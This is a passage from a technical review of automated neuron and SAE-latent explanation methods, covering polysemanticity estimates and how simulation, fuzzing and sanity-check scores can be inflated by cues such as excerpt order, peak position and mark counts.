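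Both sets are necessary. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests based only on newly generated inputs favour explanations that are too narrow, because they measure how the unit responds to the concept but not what else activates it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for image models, has this limitation. It groups the images that most activate a neuron, proposes concepts for each group, and uses an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. It then measures the activation rate, the share of new pictures to which the neuron responds strongly.

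This check can expose concepts that appear in a neuron's top-activating images by coincidence. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, those images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beards had probably just appeared in the same pictures. Across neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for the method's concepts and 58% for those of CLIP-Dissect, the best competitor. Some of this lead probably comes from the method's design, since it looks for neurons with a clear response and removes concepts that fail the check. The check also doesn't detect what else a neuron responds to, so a neuron that responds to both curly coats and trains would still get 0.98 for the coats.

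### Whether the phrase or the neuron is at fault

A low F1 can mean that the explainer wrote the wrong phrase for a neuron with a simple function, or that no short phrase would be right. The "days of the week" neuron looks like a case of the wrong phrase. Huang and colleagues found that it also fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it misses have no "on" before them. The explanation is therefore both too broad and too narrow. A phrase such as "days and websites that follow the word 'on'" would correct many errors of both kinds, though not all, since the neuron also fires in "every Wednesday".

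The explanation "small or minor changes" is also easy to fix, because "words for the size of a change" would cover both small and big changes. Among 100 explanations with unpredicted firing, the researchers found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of the concept, such as "above" for a neuron explained as "below". In most error cases, though, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation. Listing both concepts would take more than one short phrase.

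Sometimes the wording makes it impossible to say whether an explanation is right. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires only on full stops, and the test contains equal numbers of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, precision is 1 for a reader who takes "specifically" as a restriction and 0.33 for one who takes it as introducing an example. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is just as ambiguous. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, so their error rates probably understate this problem. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

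They also doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain. Later evidence is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make verbs agree with their subjects when every other unit in the tested layers was fixed at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they measured the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. However, finding 200 neurons that perform a task together doesn't show that each one has a function that can be described in a phrase.

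### One main job or several

A short phrase is less likely to be right about a neuron that responds to many unrelated things. *NeuronScope* estimates how many meanings a typical neuron has. Its explainer drafts descriptions from the neuron's top-activating text, splits them into single conditions such as "activates on the symbol #", and groups conditions with similar meanings. Each group counts as one meaning. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

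These counts are probably too high for neurons in general. *NeuronScope* examined the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, which are likely to respond to more things than the rest. It also counts meanings by grouping sentences about the neuron, so two descriptions of one pattern can count as two meanings. One Llama neuron was given three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns of any kind. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each meaning contains the one before it. Transluce's single description of the same neuron seems more informative than the three together. It mentions Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and other American cities linked with universities. The grouping can also lose meanings. For another neuron, an early draft mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but all six final explanations are about symbols and fragments of computer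 code.

Cammarata reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He started OpenAI's explanation project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Neurons in newer models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and he calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By the most generous measure in the 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the 90% figure somewhat, since a neuron whose positive and negative values respond to unrelated things counts as two clean poles.

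The rest of the disagreement is largely about weak activations and what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and regards these as offshoots of the main job. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the explanation "the *Titanic*" misses every steam engine the neuron responds to, and its recall falls. A neuron can therefore have one main job by Cammarata's standard even if its explanation has a recall of 0.5 by Huang and colleagues' measure. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on the threshold, and estimates from small samples that the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% when only strong activations count.

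Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. On each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen MLPs (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026). Inneratom-ai then measured what share of neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which uses ordinary MLPs as GPT-2 does, the share ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Weaker activations evidently matter more in these models, so an explanation that covers only the strongest activations leaves out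 more of what the model uses.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's computation instead of what makes them fire. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that adds one concept at a time can still fire in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of this neuron's inputs would suggest two meanings, and an explanation that named only one of them would have poor recall. Transluce's automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

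## How much of the score can be earned without the explanation

Without a useful explanation, a simulator could still score above zero by predicting that neurons tend to respond to unusual words. The way researchers choose and cut the excerpts can also make a neuron's activations easier to predict. Chen measured how high a score can get without help from the explanation.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

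Chen compares simulators with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words in the excerpts. The rules use only facts about how the scoring set was built, such as a token's position in its excerpt and which excerpt it belongs to. For example, one rule predicts 1 for the middle token of every excerpt and 0 for all others. If this rule scores as high as the simulator, the simulator's score is not, by itself, evidence for the explanation.

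A second control keeps the simulator and the excerpts but shuffles the explanations, so that each unit gets one written for a different unit. Any score the simulator still earns can't be due to the right explanation. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that uses no explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation is no higher than that rule's.

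An explanation can pass both tests and still be partly wrong, as "year 2000 and 2001" would be for the neuron that fires only on "2000".

### Finding the right excerpt and the right token

The correlation score pools the tokens from all excerpts, so a simulator can earn credit in two ways. It can predict which excerpts have a high average activation, and it can predict which tokens within an excerpt stand out. The pooled correlation splits exactly into these two parts:

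$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s^2}}_{\text{within excerpts}} \;+\; \underbrace{r_b\,\eta_a\,\eta_s}_{\text{between excerpts}}$$

Here $\eta_a^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and $\eta_s^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations. $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and simulated excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length. $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and simulated activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens. The split works because the remainders sum to zero within every excerpt, so their products with the excerpt averages also sum to zero.

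Suppose the scoring set has two three-token excerpts, "opens on Tuesday" and "bread and cheese", and the neuron's activations are 0, 1, 5 on the first and 0, 0, 0 on the second. The excerpt averages are 2 and 0, and they account for 30% of the variance, so $\eta_a$ is 0.548.

| Prediction | opens on Tuesday | bread and cheese | Within excerpts | Between excerpts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
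| Same value throughout each excerpt | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Right token and right excerpt | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.245 | 0.980 |
| Right token, equal excerpt averages | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.822 | 0 | 0.822 |

The prediction in the first row gets a respectable score without distinguishing "Tuesday" from "opens". Any prediction that gives all the tokens in an excerpt the same value scores $r_b\,\eta_a$, which is at most $\eta_a$. It scores exactly $\eta_a$ if it uses each excerpt's true average.

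### The result for OpenAI's neurons

Chen applied this to a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using the explanations, excerpts and simulated activations OpenAI had published. The excerpts were the usual mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

| Prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 for the middle token of each excerpt, 0 elsewhere | 0.004 |
| GPT-4's simulated activations | 0.160 |
| 1 for every token in the first five excerpts in the file, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 |
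| Each excerpt's true average activation, for all its tokens | 0.288 |

The file-order rule works because OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first. It outscored GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4's input did not include this order, so it could not have used the same rule. The last row uses the true activations, which no simulator has, so it shows the highest possible score for predictions that are constant within each excerpt.

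The comparison makes GPT-4 look worse than it is. Knowing which five excerpts activate a neuron most is valuable, and an explanation that correctly names their topic deserves credit for that. GPT-4 also seems to have earned most of its score from differences within excerpts. Its average $r_w$ was 0.143 and its average $r_b$ was 0.270, which the formula turns into about 0.13 within excerpts and 0.02 between them. This is only a rough estimate because the formula applies to one neuron at a time. GPT-4 therefore had some information about individual tokens that the file-order rule lacks, but not much, since a correlation of 0.143 corresponds to about 2% of the variance within excerpts.

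High scores are much harder than low ones to get from excerpt averages alone. With $\eta_a$ at 0.288, a simulator that predicted the excerpt averages perfectly would still need an $r_w$ of at least 0.78 to score 0.8. For many well-explained neurons, $\eta_a$ is probably lower. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in each of the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else, $\eta_a$ is only 0.09, because one peak hardly changes the average of 64 tokens. Chen's result is therefore a reason to distrust small differences between low scores, but it does not account for scores above 0.8. The exception would be a neuron that stays active throughout certain passages, such as text in French, since its $\eta_a$ could be high.

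The split also helps compare simulators. Chen gave the same explanations and excerpts to Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Jev averaged 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. It beat GPT-4 by 0.037, but 0.027 of this lead came from differences between excerpts and only 0.010 from differences within them, so Jev was mainly better at predicting which excerpts would activate the neuron. Jev's lead disappeared when Chen used rank correlation instead.

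### Newly cut excerpts

The middle-token rule scores 0.004 on OpenAI's excerpts, which shows that a token's position in them doesn't reveal where a neuron fires. Other scoring sets have excerpts that make the position predictable. For one SAE on GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia stores 17-token excerpts cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle. Across 500 latents, 91% of the activating excerpts peak on the ninth token, and the middle-token rule scores 0.732.

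A simulator trained on such excerpts could learn the pattern instead of learning to use explanations. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts for 360 latents and tested it on 100 others. It scored 0.526 with explanations. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much.

Chen removed the position cue by cutting new 64-token excerpts from web text for 49 latents. Each latent had five excerpts in which it was active at a random position, and usually five random excerpts. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on these excerpts. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and did better with the real explanation on 46 of the 49 latents. About 0.285 of its score came from within excerpts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

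These results are good evidence that a simulator can use an explanation to find the right tokens, and that little of the score on these excerpts comes from general guesses about the text. But they cover only one SAE, and Jev's developers have not disclosed its design. Jev also scored well above the 0.166 available from the true excerpt averages, but that difference was not statistically significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests.

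Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored excerpts, about 0.15 more than on the new ones. A further experiment suggested that the drop came from excerpt length rather than the position cue. Chen cut excerpts around the same activations to either 17 or 64 tokens, with the peak either in the middle or at a random position. The shorter excerpts raised Jev's score by 0.084, while putting the peak in the middle lowered it by 0.006. Scores from excerpts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, even if the explanations and the simulator are the same.

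Chen did not find that the position cue distorted the ranking of latents. Latents that scored well with Jev on the stored excerpts usually scored well on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.73). Jev's scores on the stored excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. This is only weak evidence that the cue leaves the ranking intact, because it's unclear whether the test could have detected a distorted one. When Chen deliberately added a position cue to the new excerpts, Jev's scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so there was no distortion for the test to detect.

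### Counting marks

Fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, can have an even stronger cue: the number of marks. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for the same SAE, excerpts that activate the latent have 1.9 marked tokens on average, while the others have 3.6. The averages differ because the program marks only the stronger activations in an activating excerpt, but counts weak activations too when it sets the number of marks in the other excerpts.

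A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that took the test. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating excerpts and the accuracy on non-activating ones, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of marks used in the non-activating excerpts. A version without this information scored 0.902 on 500 other latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

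At least one of the language models apparently didn't count marks, although they all could have. Chen gave the non-activating excerpts the same patterns of marks as the activating ones, which reduced the counting rule's accuracy to 0.499. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that produced the stored scores, changed by only 0.001.

### Explanations of untrained networks

Even if a score depends on the explanation, the explanation may describe a pattern that the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models as they were before training. Llama-3.1-70B then explained 100 latents from each SAE, and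 the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. But the test does not give everything a high score. As a control, the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each input token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and scores were close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The latents they show from the trained Pythia-6.9B scored between about 0.63 and 0.99.

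A random network can have latents that are easy to explain because it treats the same token consistently. "Papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and the random weights transform that list but leave the token distinguishable from others. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, the SAE found a latent that fires on "papers", and Llama's explanation included the word. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in text or add some of their own, and small experiments gave some support to both ideas.

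The explanation of the "papers" latent correctly describes when the latent fires, so its high score is justified. But the network has random weights, so it has not learned to use the word for anything. A high score is therefore evidence that a unit's activations follow a describable pattern, but not that training produced the pattern.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that doesn't show up in the average scores, by measuring how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. Latents from random models mostly fired on one token or a few, even in later layers, and those that fired on a wider range tended to have low scores. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still scored high. A high score is therefore better evidence of learning when the latent responds to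 many different words with a common meaning than when it responds to one word.

The result may not carry over to neurons. Training an SAE searches a layer for directions that are active only occasionally, and in a random network many of these will activate on single tokens. Neurons aren't selected for occasional activity. A neuron in a random network responds to an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, so a short phrase would probably describe it poorly. Repeating OpenAI's procedure on a randomised GPT-2 XL would show how much of the 0.15 average depends on training.

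### Latents with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained subject model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder contains the direction each latent adds when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. In one baseline, they let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

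GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using up to 15 passages that strongly activated each latent. For each latent, it then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated it. Half of them did. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with nearly random decoder directions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

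Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and describe this as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. Randomising the encoder, which did lower the scores, is the more relevant of their two baselines for judging explanations, because the description and its score concern when a latent is active, and that depends on the encoder. In the SAE that scored 0.88, the encoder was trained, so its latents could have had clear activation patterns that the descriptions captured correctly, whatever their decoder directions were.

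The decoder directions were also less random than they sound, because the limit on how far they could move left room for a good deal of learning. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

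The same baseline scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, about the same as the trained SAE's 0.72. This test uses latents to change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there. It searches for the best combination of latents for each edit, so a high score is only weak evidence that any single latent has the effect its description suggests.

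### Changing the pipeline settings

The score for the same latent can vary with choices unrelated to the subject model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for SAE latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one setting at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent's score stays the same when the setting changes, while a value near 0 means two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for different latents. The table shows the results for the correlation score.

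| What the researchers changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of activating excerpts | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Paraphrasing an explanation barely changed its score. This is reassuring, because a score that depended on exact wording would suggest that the explainer was passing information to the simulator through the wording rather than the meaning. But changing the excerpts made a latent's score almost unpredictable. The ten best-scoring latents from one draw of excerpts were no more likely than randomly chosen latents to be among the ten best from another. In Pythia-160M, the draw of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

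Some variation between text collections is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. Such differences can't explain the effect of redrawing excerpts from the same collection, and the ranking was just as unstable between two collections of general web text. The explanations stayed similar in meaning when the scores changed. Average scores moved much less than individual ones, so a researcher looking only at averages would miss the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin also found considerable noise when repeating other standard tests on the same SAE.

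Scores are sometimes more stable than this. Chen's rank correlation of 0.73 came from two sets of excerpts that differed in source, length and composition. The studies used different subject models, latents and simulators, and it's unclear which of these explains the difference in stability. Until someone finds out, anyone choosing a latent or neuron by its score should score it again on new excerpts.

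Repeating the measurement does not reveal a cue that is present every time. If every excerpt has its peak in the middle, the middle-token rule will score well on each draw, and the scores can be stable even if the explanation contributes little. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule next to every score, along with the part of a simulation score that comes from within excerpts. For new scoring sets, he recommends cutting excerpts at random positions and, in fuzzing, using the same patterns of marks for activating and non-activating excerpts.
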